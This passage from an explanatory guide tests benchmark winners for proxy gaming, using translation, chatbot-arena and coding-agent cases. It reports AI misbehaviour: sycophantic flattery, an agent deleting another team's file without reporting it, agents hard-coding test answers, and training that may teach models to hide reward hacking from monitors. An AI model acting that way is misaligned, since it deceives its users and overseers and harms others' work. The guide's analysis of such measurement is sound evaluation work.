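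- XCOMET-XL and MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL, models trained to predict human ratings with the help of a reference translation by a person;
- CometKiwi-XL, which does the same without a reference;
- grades from two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, also without a reference.

Kocmi and colleagues ranked translation systems by a combination of several scores, partly to limit the benefit of tuning a system to any one of them. Shy-hunyuan-MT, with only 7 billion parameters, came first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later judged. Before the human results were in, Kocmi and colleagues warned that the ranking might still favour systems optimised for such metrics.

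*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported the human results. For most language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100. Shy-hunyuan-MT had ranked first in the automatic evaluation for 15 pairs, but in the human evaluation it was the best machine system for only one of them, English to Korean. Its median place among the machine systems was fourth. On the 13 pairs that used the 0–100 scale, its median regret (the gap to the best machine system) was 3.2 points.

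Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's training may explain the difference. Its developers had rewarded it for high scores from XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of XCOMET-XL, and from the language model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 graded translations with the same family of prompts that the organisers used for GPT-4.1 and Command A.

The organisers published each score separately, so we can see what a buyer would have learned from re-ranking under each one. The table covers the 14 language pairs that have these scores (13 for CometKiwi-XL). The other two pairs used a simpler metric.

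| Score | Shy-hunyuan-MT still first | Score's leader was also the best machine system under human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 13 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 11 of 14, plus one tie | 1 of 14 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 5 of 13, plus two ties | 0 of 13 |
| Grades from Command A | 5 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Grades from GPT-4.1 | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

A buyer who checked the choice with XCOMET-XL would have been reassured 13 times, 12 of them wrongly. That metric is closely related to the training reward, so it shares the reward's errors. It changed the winner only for English to Italian, where it ranked a system called Laniqo first and the annotators ranked Laniqo last of 18.

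MetricX would have been almost as misleading, although it had no reported role in the training. Learned metrics tend to correlate with one another, as the organisers note, so a system that exploits one can also gain on others. A second metric from a different developer may therefore give a buyer little independent evidence.

Re-ranking by GPT-4.1's grades worked much better. It replaced the winner in 13 of the 14 language pairs, and in 12 of those the annotators agreed that another machine system was better. The exception was English to Korean, where the annotators rated no machine system above the original winner. In Japanese to Chinese, the winner stayed first even though the annotators placed it fourth among the machine systems. The grades' success at finding the right replacement is less impressive than it looks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the annotators' best machine system in 11 of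 the 14 pairs, so always picking it would have done better.

The 14 language pairs are also far from independent tests, because they all involve one winner, trained once, under the same five scores. If some quirk made GPT-4.1 score this system too low, the quirk would appear in every pair.

Selection alone makes any leader slip, so a fall as small as Shy-hunyuan-MT's, to a median of fourth place, is weak evidence of gaming. But its automatic lead was unusually large and should have survived ordinary slippage. For English to Russian, it scored 1.0 on the organisers' scale, where lower is better, and the next eight systems scored between 4.2 and 5.3, so its lead was about three times the spread among those eight. The organisers also saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or to choose among their outputs.

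No human evaluation compared the system with a version trained without the metric rewards, so it isn't clear how much of its lead on automatic metrics was inflation. The tuning didn't ruin the system, which reached the top group in 10 language pairs among entries limited to 20 billion parameters and public training data. It may still be the right choice for a buyer who needs a small model.

A second entry is easier to interpret because its method is simple. In *Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation*, Tan and Monz (2025) describe Kaze-MT, which used an off-the-shelf language model without further training. For each paragraph, it generated 512 translations, ranked them by three automatic metrics and submitted the one with the best average rank. It came 4th of 41 systems in the automatic ranking and somewhere between 8th and 13th in the human evaluation.

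Two of the three metrics were closely related to metrics in the official ranking, though none was identical. Tan and Monz say this may have inflated their automatic ranking. They weren't trying to deceive anyone, and choosing the best of many drafts is a sensible way to improve a translation, but any inflation would still count as gaming in the sense used here. Measuring it would require comparing human scores for the selected draft with those for a randomly chosen one.

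### Rankings that change without gaming

The WMT results also contain drops in ranking that tuning doesn't explain. For English to Egyptian Arabic, annotators gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 77.0. This was by far Shy-hunyuan-MT's largest gap to the best machine system among the 15 language pairs where it had ranked first on automatic metrics. But half of the 18 human-judged machine systems scored below 4, including off-the-shelf models such as AyaExpanse-8B. Kocmi and colleagues observe that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task asked for the Egyptian variety. Automatic metrics that don't take the target language as an input would probably fail to detect this.

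For a buyer who needs Egyptian Arabic, the model that ranked first on the automatic metric was a terrible choice, and any other metric that exposed the problem would have been valuable. But it would have revealed a gap in the automatic metric without showing whether anyone had trained a model to exploit it.

English to Maasai is a similar case. The only metric the organisers used there was chrF++, which counts matching characters and words between a translation and the reference. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by chrF++ but fifth among the machine systems by the annotators' scores. However, the best system scored 9.8 out of 100, many systems wrote Swahili instead of Maasai, and the correlation between the annotators' scores was only 0.17. The translations were unusable and judged too inconsistently for their ranking to support any conclusion about gaming.

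Errors in the reference answers can also reorder candidates. *REBEAL* (2026) corrupted the reference translations for nine translation systems in seven ways, leaving the systems themselves unchanged. Five types of corruption reversed at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems. Swapping names and other entities in the references reversed 8 pairs (a tau of 0.56) under chrF and BERTScore, which compare texts directly, but only 2 or 3 under two learned metrics. When the references were in the wrong language, the learned metrics shifted but chrF was almost unaffected.

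All of these reversals would wrongly suggest gaming, since the systems could not have exploited errors that someone added later. If the winner loses only on metrics that compare its output with references, the references should be checked for errors before the developer is suspected of gaming.

### Style control and Llama 4 Maverick

Re-ranking can also test a specific suspicion. People who vote on LMArena seemed to favour long answers with a lot of formatting, so in August 2024 the site introduced "style control". It adds style to the Bradley–Terry model behind the leaderboard:

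P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B + γ(x_A − x_B)).

Here q is a model's quality score, x measures features of its answer such as length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The votes determine both the quality scores and γ, the weight given to style. If voters prefer longer answers regardless of which model wrote them, γ accounts for that preference and the quality scores no longer include it.

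GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped noticeably under style control, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. A drop like this shows that part of a model's position is associated with style, but not that the developer was trying to win votes or that the style is a fault. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, and a statistical adjustment can't fully separate length from content. Whether to rank with or without style control depends on what the buyer wants from an answer, so the two rankings measure different qualities in the sense used above.

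In a case the following spring, the tuning was no longer in doubt. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it reported a high LMArena score for an experimental chat version of one of them, Maverick. That version ranked second on the leaderboard, and fifth with style control, but it wasn't the model Meta had released for download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to human voters. It then tested the downloadable model, which entered the leaderboard in about 32nd place.

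Style control had given only a small hint of gaming, since a drop from second to fifth is well within what selection predicts, and other models moved further without any gaming. The 30-place gap came from a different test, which kept the metric and changed the candidate, so it can't be read as a failed re-ranking. It does give a rough idea of how much the customisation gained in votes, which is closer to the direct comparison that the translation results lack. Voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, so someone who wants a pleasant chat partner might not call this gaming. But the published score was for a version that buyers who downloaded Maverick couldn't get.

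### Alternatives that share the flaw

A model that ranks first by gaming one metric can stay first under other metrics that reward the same flaw. The best evidence for this comes from experiments on training language models, because researchers can track both a proxy and a stand-in for true quality throughout training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, studies reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on this "gold" model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy score and tracked the gold score.

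The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d measure how far this selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The gold score then follows the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls after that, while the proxy score keeps rising. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about the best of 1,400 answers, with a gold score of 1.25. Selecting the best of 60,000 would lower it to about 1.16.

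Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, produced a curve with a different formula that also rose and then fell. The earlier model of Goodhart's law assumes independent, normally distributed discrepancies, which can't cause such a fall, so the proxies must have had errors of another kind.

The word "gamed" needs care because light optimisation for a proxy improved the answers, as it did for the search systems, and only heavy optimisation made them worse. The experiment is also limited because its gold standard is another model. It measures how far small reward models can diverge from a large one, and people may differ from both.

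Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether several proxies are harder to fool than one. They trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings, differing only in the random seed, which affected the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. The gold standard was again a larger reward model. In some runs they made 25% of the training labels wrong, to imitate the disagreement among human raters. They combined the five scores in three ways:

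- the mean;
- the lowest of the five, called worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus a penalty that grows with the disagreement among the five.

With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, ranking the answers by their lowest score or penalised mean across the scoring models kept the gold score from falling. The plain mean failed to do this when the labels were noisy. One model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the mean by itself, so a buyer has good reason to look at each re-ranking separately instead of averaging the alternative metrics.

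Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Taking the lowest of the five scores reduced it, but eliminated it only when the researchers also added a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. Without the penalty, even the lowest score could keep improving while the gold score got worse. Re-ranking by the lowest score would then place a later model above an earlier one that was better. Training with different random seeds removes some errors, but the five scoring models can still share others because they learned from the same labels and started from the same pretrained model.

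Re-ranking has an advantage over these experiments because a candidate on a buyer's list has usually had no chance to train on the buyer's alternative metrics, unless they are public benchmarks. Coste and colleagues optimised the language model directly for the combined score, so it could exploit all five proxies. If a candidate hasn't trained on the alternatives, the errors it learned to exploit will raise its score under one of them only if that metric shares those errors with whatever the developer did train on, as XCOMET-XL did with XCOMET-XXL.

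A second metric can overlap almost completely with the proxy. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length, not correctness. The paper also tracked a second score built from the same three features.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
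| Second score (same features) | 0.836 | 0.982 |
| Answered in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, of all 320 questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, of the questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

If the two versions of the model were candidates, the trained one would win on both the reward and the second score. Checking whether its citations looked genuine would not have revealed the problem either. Every case name extracted from its answers on a smaller test set had a plausible form, but that doesn't establish that the cases exist. Accuracy over all questions does reveal the problem.

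Accuracy over answered questions doesn't reveal the gaming. The model's responses had grown until they hit a limit of 256 tokens (pieces of text), which cut off the answer because it was supposed to come last. Accuracy over the remaining answers rose, but there were only about 35 of them, so the increase may be chance. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say whether the model had also learned to avoid giving a definite answer. An analyst who drops missing answers from the average, as some of the medical competitions did, would have kept the gamed model in first place.

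Selection can exploit a flaw that metrics share, even without any training. For the 2026 round of WMT, *In the Blind* (2026) built substitute reference translations by choosing among 80,063 machine translations with metrics that need no reference. The metrics scored fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations, and the first version of the method selected large amounts of it. Re-ranking the candidates with another metric of the same type would not have prevented this. A simple language identification program solved the problem. It measures translation quality far more crudely than the learned metrics do, but it is a useful alternative because its errors are completely different.

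### When every measurement looked good

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 is the best-known case of reviews missing a problem in a released product. The update made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, which the company published on 2 May, describes how the model passed its reviews.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results, launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

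The positive results were weaker evidence than you would expect from their number. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it said this had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Users who like being flattered tend both to rate flattering answers highly and to prefer the flattering version in an A/B test, so the test probably had the same error as the reward. The offline evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general helpfulness, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery.

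The testers' impressions had no score, but they came closest to a gold evaluation because they were direct judgements of the behaviour that turned out to matter. This case doesn't establish that a few doubtful testers should always outweigh the measurements. OpenAI's account covers one launch that went wrong, and there is no matching count of launches where testers had similar doubts and the model turned out fine.

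### What a fall or a survival justifies

The evidence that a re-ranking gives about gaming can be calculated with three rates. Let p be the share of winners whose proxy score is gamed, a the share of gamed winners that fall, and b the share of honest winners that fall. The probability that a fallen winner was gamed is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The table assumes that one winner in five is gamed. The values of a are invented. The values of b are based on the previous section, where an honest winner among ten candidates lost first place about half the time under a metric with a correlation of 0.8, and fell unusually far one time in twenty.

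| Alternative, and what counts as a fall | a | b | Gamed, if it falls | Gamed, if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, any loss of first place | 0.8 | 0.5 | 29% | 9% |
| Independent errors, only unusually large falls | 0.6 | 0.05 | 75% | 10% |
| Shares the flaw, any loss of first place | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13% | 26% |

Merely losing first place raises the probability of gaming from 20% to 29%, which doesn't justify accusing anyone. An unusually large fall is much stronger evidence, but only if such falls really happen 5% of the time without gaming. That rate accounts only for chance, and faulty references, a missing dialect or a difference in what the metrics measure would all raise it.

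In the last row, the alternative metric shares the flaw, so gaming helps the winner on both metrics. Gamed winners therefore survive more often than other winners, and a winner that falls is slightly less likely to have been gamed than one that survives. The XCOMET-XL row in the table of translation results looks like an example of this.

A fall in rank is therefore a reason to doubt the choice and look for the cause. The case for gaming is strong when there is other evidence for it, such as a known training reward, a candidate that differs from the released product, or a winner that does worse as the alternative metrics become less similar to what it was trained on. Shy-hunyuan-MT shows this last pattern. It won 13 times out of 14 under the metric most similar to its training reward, and 1 out of 14 under GPT-4.1's grades.

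If the chosen model still ranks first under other metrics, a buyer can be confident that the choice doesn't depend on whatever those metrics changed. This makes gaming less likely only if the other metrics' errors are independent of the proxy's, which a buyer can rarely verify. Passing ten related metrics is little more evidence than passing one. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, passed almost every check.

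Nobody appears to have measured a or b on a large set of winners. Most published cases became known because something went wrong, so they include very few genuine winners, which are needed to estimate b, the false-alarm rate. Re-ranking by GPT-4.1 grades moved the translation winner out of first place in 13 of 14 language pairs, but people confirmed it as the best machine system in only one of the 14. The re-ranking wrongly demoted it in that pair, and this single case is the entire sample for b.

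WMT could provide better figures over time, because many teams describe how they trained their systems and people judge the leading ones every year. An analyst could take the systems that automatic metrics rank first and compare how often they drop in the human ranking when their developers did and didn't use metrics in training. The 2025 round adds only one data point to that comparison, because the same system came first in nearly all the automatic rankings.

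## Acting on the result, with a complete worked check

In December 2026, a year after picking Claude Sonnet 4.5, the software team has to choose again. This time it wants an agent that will work on its code for hours with little supervision. Its proxy metric is the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the index, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third. These are the candidates, and Fable 5.2 is the winner, with 65 points according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

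The team lists the alternative metrics in two groups. The first covers how well a model does professional work, which the index is meant to measure. It includes the index's component tests and earlier versions of the index. The second covers whether an agent works honestly, because an unsupervised agent that fakes a result can do more harm than one that admits failure.

The team also sets d, the smallest regret that would justify acting, at one percentage point in the share of runs with cheating. An unsupervised agent can do damage before anyone notices, so the team will treat an unresolved result as a reason for caution.

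### Re-ranking by how often the agents cheat

On 1 December, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means getting a good result by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

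| | Place on the index | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 8.0% |

Fable and Astra change places, and the other two pairs keep their order. The reversal rate and tau are therefore both 0.33, and winner retention is zero out of one.

Tau is nearly useless with three models. It can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, and two unrelated rankings give 0.33 or more half the time and agree perfectly one time in six.

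The regret is more informative. Keeping Fable costs 3.3 points on this measure, but the measurement is noisy. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same 4.1% rate as Fable. Suppose that Fable's range is the same and that the two models' errors are independent. If Astra's upper limit lies u points above its measured rate, the lower limit of the regret is about

3.3 − √(2.9² + u²),

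where 2.9 is the distance from 4.1% down to 1.2%. The result is above zero only if u is less than about 1.6, which would put Astra's upper limit below 2.4%. With u at 1.5, the regret ranges from about 0 to 7 points. That range includes the team's d of one point, so the result is unresolved, and the team treats it as caution.

The cheating may also be concentrated in a few scenarios, which the average would not show. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between Fable and Astra. Gray Swan publishes its results for each of its 11 environments, so the team can leave out one environment at a time and see whether Astra stays ahead.

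The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a second benchmark, CheatBench, to measure how often models take forbidden shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer key. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek were at 75% and Grok at 78%. If the benchmark also covers OpenAI's models, as IT Brew's description of it as covering each of the major models suggests, they cheated at least 39% of the time, although OpenAI has the four lowest rates on Gray Swan's benchmark. The OpenAI models on CheatBench may be older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the evidence that Astra is more honest than Anthropic's models comes from one benchmark, and another with a similar aim seems to favour Anthropic.

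The case against Gemini 4 Neon is clearer. Astra does better on the index and also on cheating, where the 7.2-point gap is probably more than noise. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons also succeeded on the first try 5.7% of the time with Neon, compared with 1.4% for Astra. Unless Neon is much cheaper for the team's work, the choice is between Fable and Astra.

### Re-ranking on the components

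In the previous generation of models, a change to the index's tests erased one company's lead over the other. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2 of the index. For version 4.3, Artificial Analysis updated one test, Terminal-Bench, and added another that measures how well agents automate office workflows. The two models then tied at 53 points, though neither had changed.

The order was reversed on one test that Artificial Analysis published in September, GDP.pdf, which asks questions about 100 long professional documents. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra completed 33.2% of the tasks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol 28.2% and Fable 5.1 26.2%. A task counts as complete only if the answer meets every one of its criteria. This rule magnifies small differences. There are 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per document. If each document is one task and the criteria are independent, a model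 that meets 90.0% of the criteria completes about 26% of the tasks, and one that meets 91.7% completes about 33%. So a seven-point gap in the published score could come from a gap of less than two points in the share of criteria met.

Whether that rule makes sense depends on the work. One missed exclusion may ruin a legal filing. A software team whose engineers correct small mistakes anyway would learn more from the share of criteria met.

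The team should record which of its two finalists leads on each component and by how much, then look first at the coding and command-line tests. If Fable leads on those but loses on document reading, the loss hardly matters for this purchase.

### Why the cheating result does not show a gamed index

The cheating rate and the index measure different qualities. A model can be the best at professional work and still cheat in 4% of the runs that tempt it to, so Fable's drop from first to second isn't evidence that its index score is inflated. But the check can't rule out the selection effect, because three models are too few to estimate the correlation between two metrics.

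The two qualities are connected, though. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes agents that hard-code solutions to the automated tests that check their work. An agent that does this on a benchmark raises its score.

For a rough upper limit on the effect of cheating, suppose each model cheated as often on the index's pass-or-fail tasks as in Gray Swan's scenarios, and every time it did, a failure became a pass. Fable's pass rate on those tasks would then be about 4 points too high and Astra's about 1 point too high, enough to reverse a lead of up to 3 points. The real effect is probably much smaller, since ordinary benchmark tasks offer fewer openings to cheat. Measuring it would require reading the agents' benchmark runs and counting every run with cheating as a failure. If the winner changed after *that* re-ranking, it would be good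 evidence of proxy gaming.

### Reviewing only the finalists

The most informative response to a failed check is a gold evaluation, which takes less work because the check has reduced the number of candidates. The team's engineers only need to review patches from Fable and Astra. They should do this without knowing which model wrote each patch, and look for faked results as well as bad code.

Suppose the engineers would accept one model's patch and reject the other's on 20% of tasks. To detect a true difference of D in the acceptance rate four times in five, the team needs about

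n = 7.84 × 0.20 / D²

tasks, where 7.84 is the usual constant for a 95% test with that chance of success. A difference of 10 percentage points (D = 0.10) takes 157 tasks, or 314 reviews. A difference of 5 points takes four times as many.

Few teams can carry out more than 1,200 reviews to choose a model they may soon replace. If 157 tasks show no clear difference, it is reasonable to stop there, report both models as acceptable, and choose by price or convenience. This also suits leaderboard publishers, because readers can choose from the acceptable models according to their own needs. Stopping there is a poor response when the models differ on something that could cause serious harm, because "no clear difference" may only mean that the review was too small to find one.

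### Safety as a minimum requirement

Averaging safety into the overall score lets a strong result elsewhere offset a dangerous one. Suppose one model scores 95 on capability and cheats in 30% of runs, and another scores 68 and cheats in 4%. If the honesty score is 100 minus the cheating rate, the first model averages 82.5 and the second 82, so the team would choose the first despite its much higher cheating rate.

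A minimum requirement avoids this. The team first removes every model that cheats more often than some limit, then ranks the rest by capability. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan recommends a target very close to 0%, because agents face temptations to cheat many times a day. With 100 temptations a day, an agent with Fable's rate would cheat about four times, and one with Astra's rate a little less than once. Neither is good enough to work without monitoring, and that may matter more to the team than the choice between them.

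The limit has to name the benchmark and specify how to treat the error range. With a 5% limit, Fable passes on its measured rate of 4.1%, but not if the team wants the whole error range below the limit. Claude Opus 5.5 would pass on Gray Swan's benchmark but fail on CheatBench, where its rate is 11%.

Each hazard also needs its own limit. Strangers can hide instructions in the web pages and bug reports a coding agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, resisted this best. Attackers succeeded within 15 tries 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, against 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A combined safety score would hide the fact that Google's models lead on this hazard but trail OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models on another.

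Before rejecting a model, the team can check whether changing its own setup solves the problem. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage a model's tendency to cheat. MIRI is less optimistic and notes that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while mentioning them in their reasoning. The team could test this by running both finalists with and without the instruction.

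### Limiting the worst regret

Sometimes the buyer trusts several metrics about equally and can't decide between them. One option is to find each model's largest regret on any of the metrics and choose the model for which it is smallest. In this invented example, all three metrics use the same scale:

| | Tests passed | Code review | Maintenance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 15 |
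| Model B | 76 | 72 | 69 | **5** |
| Model C | 65 | 75 | 74 | 15 |

Model B isn't first on any metric, but is never more than five points behind the best. A check that counted only first places would have eliminated it.

This rule treats a point on one metric as equal to a point on another, so it makes little sense to apply it directly to the index and the cheating rate. Its result also depends on candidates that nobody would choose. Suppose a fourth model scores 60, 40 and 90. Its largest regret is 35, the worst of the four, but its 90 on maintenance raises the other models' regret on that metric. B's largest regret becomes 21 and C's becomes 16, so C replaces B as the recommended model. The buyer should remove unacceptable models before calculating any regrets.

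Minimising the worst regret is sensible when one bad outcome would be expensive and the buyer can't say which metric is closest to the real work. If the buyer knows roughly how much each metric matters, a weighted average uses that knowledge, which minimising the worst regret ignores.

### Re-weighting the benchmark

Weights don't have to come from a buyer's judgement. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, learn them from data about which models people prefer. Their method, BenchAlign, gives every question in a benchmark its own weight. Model i's total is

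s_i = Σ w_m x_im,

where x_im is its score on question m and w_m is that question's weight. For every pair in which the preference data put model i above model j, the method adds a penalty of

log(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)).

The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred model leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training adjusts the weights to make the total penalty small. A question that both models answer correctly adds the same amount to each model's total, so it has no effect on that pair. A question that only the preferred model answers correctly gains weight.

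Gutierrez and colleagues used the answers of more than 4,000 models to 21,065 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They learned the weights from small and medium-sized models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often each method put two of these large models in the preferred order.

| Preference (reward model behind it) | Equal weights | Best single task | BenchAlign |
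|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 54.2% | 67.5% | 77.8% |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 48.0% | 62.1% | 62.0% |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 55.9% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| Honesty (DPA) | 56.7% | 67.9% | 74.6% |

With equal weights, the benchmark did little better than chance. In the first row, re-weighting raised Kendall's tau from about 0.08 to 0.56. Choosing the one task out of 52 that best matched the preferences produced more than half of the gain in every row, and all of it in the second.

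The preferences in this experiment came from reward models that scored each model's answers to a separate set of prompts, not directly from people. BenchAlign therefore learned to match one proxy, the reward models' scores, by re-weighting another, the benchmark questions. The results still show that old benchmark questions contain information about a preference that the plain average misses, and that this information carries over to larger models.

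The method also needs a lot of data, around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Gutierrez and colleagues found that 20 models could be enough, but only if someone who already knew the answer picked them. Reducing the number of questions was easier, and 1,500 well-chosen ones gave nearly the same accuracy.

A buyer with five candidates has only ten pairs of models from which to set thousands of weights. Many different weightings would fit those ten pairs perfectly but be no use for predicting how a sixth model would rank. BenchAlign is therefore better suited to an organisation that runs a leaderboard or has records of user preferences across hundreds of models. The software team should set a handful of weights by hand, one for each type of work, and check how far the weights can change before a different model wins.

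### Keeping some measurements unused

Once the team uses an alternative metric to choose again, that metric becomes a proxy metric. The new winner's score is partly due to luck and the metric's particular errors, as the old winner's was. If the team switches to Astra because of Gray Swan's results, it can't cite those results as confirmation that switching was right.

The remedy is to reserve some measurements in the written list before anyone sees the results. These should have different sources of error from the measurements used for the choice. For the software team, the best reserve is probably a few dozen of its own recent issues, which no model developer could have trained on. If the new winner does badly on them, that is evidence against the new choice. If the team then uses the same issues to choose a third time, it needs new ones to check that choice.

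Developers' behaviour can also make a metric less informative. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't memorise them from training data, but a developer can still train on similar scenarios. This may make the model more honest, but Mazeika warns that training could inadvertently teach models to hide what they do from monitors. A lower cheating rate next year could then mean less cheating or better concealment. One way to catch cheating is to read the model's written reasoning, but MIRI cites a finding by Kunvar Thaman that only 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale for the hacking, so the other 28% would be harder to catch this way.

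CrossMoDA, a 2021 medical imaging competition, shows what a well-protected test can establish. Programs learned from expert outlines on one kind of brain scan, then had to outline the cochleas and a type of benign tumour near the ear on another kind. *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge* (Dorent, Kujawa and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers limited tuning. Fifty-five teams used a public leaderboard based on 32 patients, each submitting at most once a day. The final ranking used 137 other patients whose scans no team saw. Sixteen teams entered this phase, and each could submit its program only once.

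The winner came first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test patients. For a single average score, that would typically mean a lead of about three standard errors or more, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were nearly tied on the team's original 95 issues. The organisers combined the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap, with the average distance between the program's boundary and the expert's, because they expected a single metric to give a less robust ranking.

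The bootstrap kept both metrics fixed, so it didn't test whether the ranking depends on the metric. All the scans came from one hospital and one scanner model, so a hospital with different equipment would still need to test the leading programs on its own scans.

### Reporting the check

A reader should be able to repeat the check from the report and see which decisions came before the results. The report should include versions and dates because public scores change. Gray Swan's launch announcement (2026) gave the lowest cheating rate as 0.7%, while press coverage of the tracker that week gave 0.8%. The report should also include who paid for each test. Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but, as Faisal notes, it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

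One page is enough. The team's report might look like this:

| Item | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Choice to make | One coding agent, to work with little supervision; December 2026 |
| Candidates | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon |
| Proxy metric and winner | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, November 2026; Fable 5.2 |
| Alternatives, fixed in advance | Professional work: index components and earlier versions. Honesty: Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark, CheatBench |
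| Missing results | CheatBench has no score for the exact versions under comparison |
| Winner under each alternative | Gray Swan: Astra. Components: listed one by one, with margins |
| Regret and range | 3.3 points on Gray Swan, roughly 0 to 7; d = 1 point |
| Level | Unresolved, treated as caution because of the stakes |
| Evidence of gaming | None from this check; the cheating rate measures a different quality |
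| Response | Drop Neon; engineers review 157 tasks from each finalist without knowing the model; monitor whichever model wins |
| Kept unused | 40 of the team's own issues from November |
| What would change the decision | A clear lead in the review, or faked results in either finalist's patches |

The row for missing results is easy to leave out, and favourable reports often go wrong by omitting it. An analyst who drops CheatBench without saying so can write that Astra won every honesty test on the list, even though only one honesty test remains.
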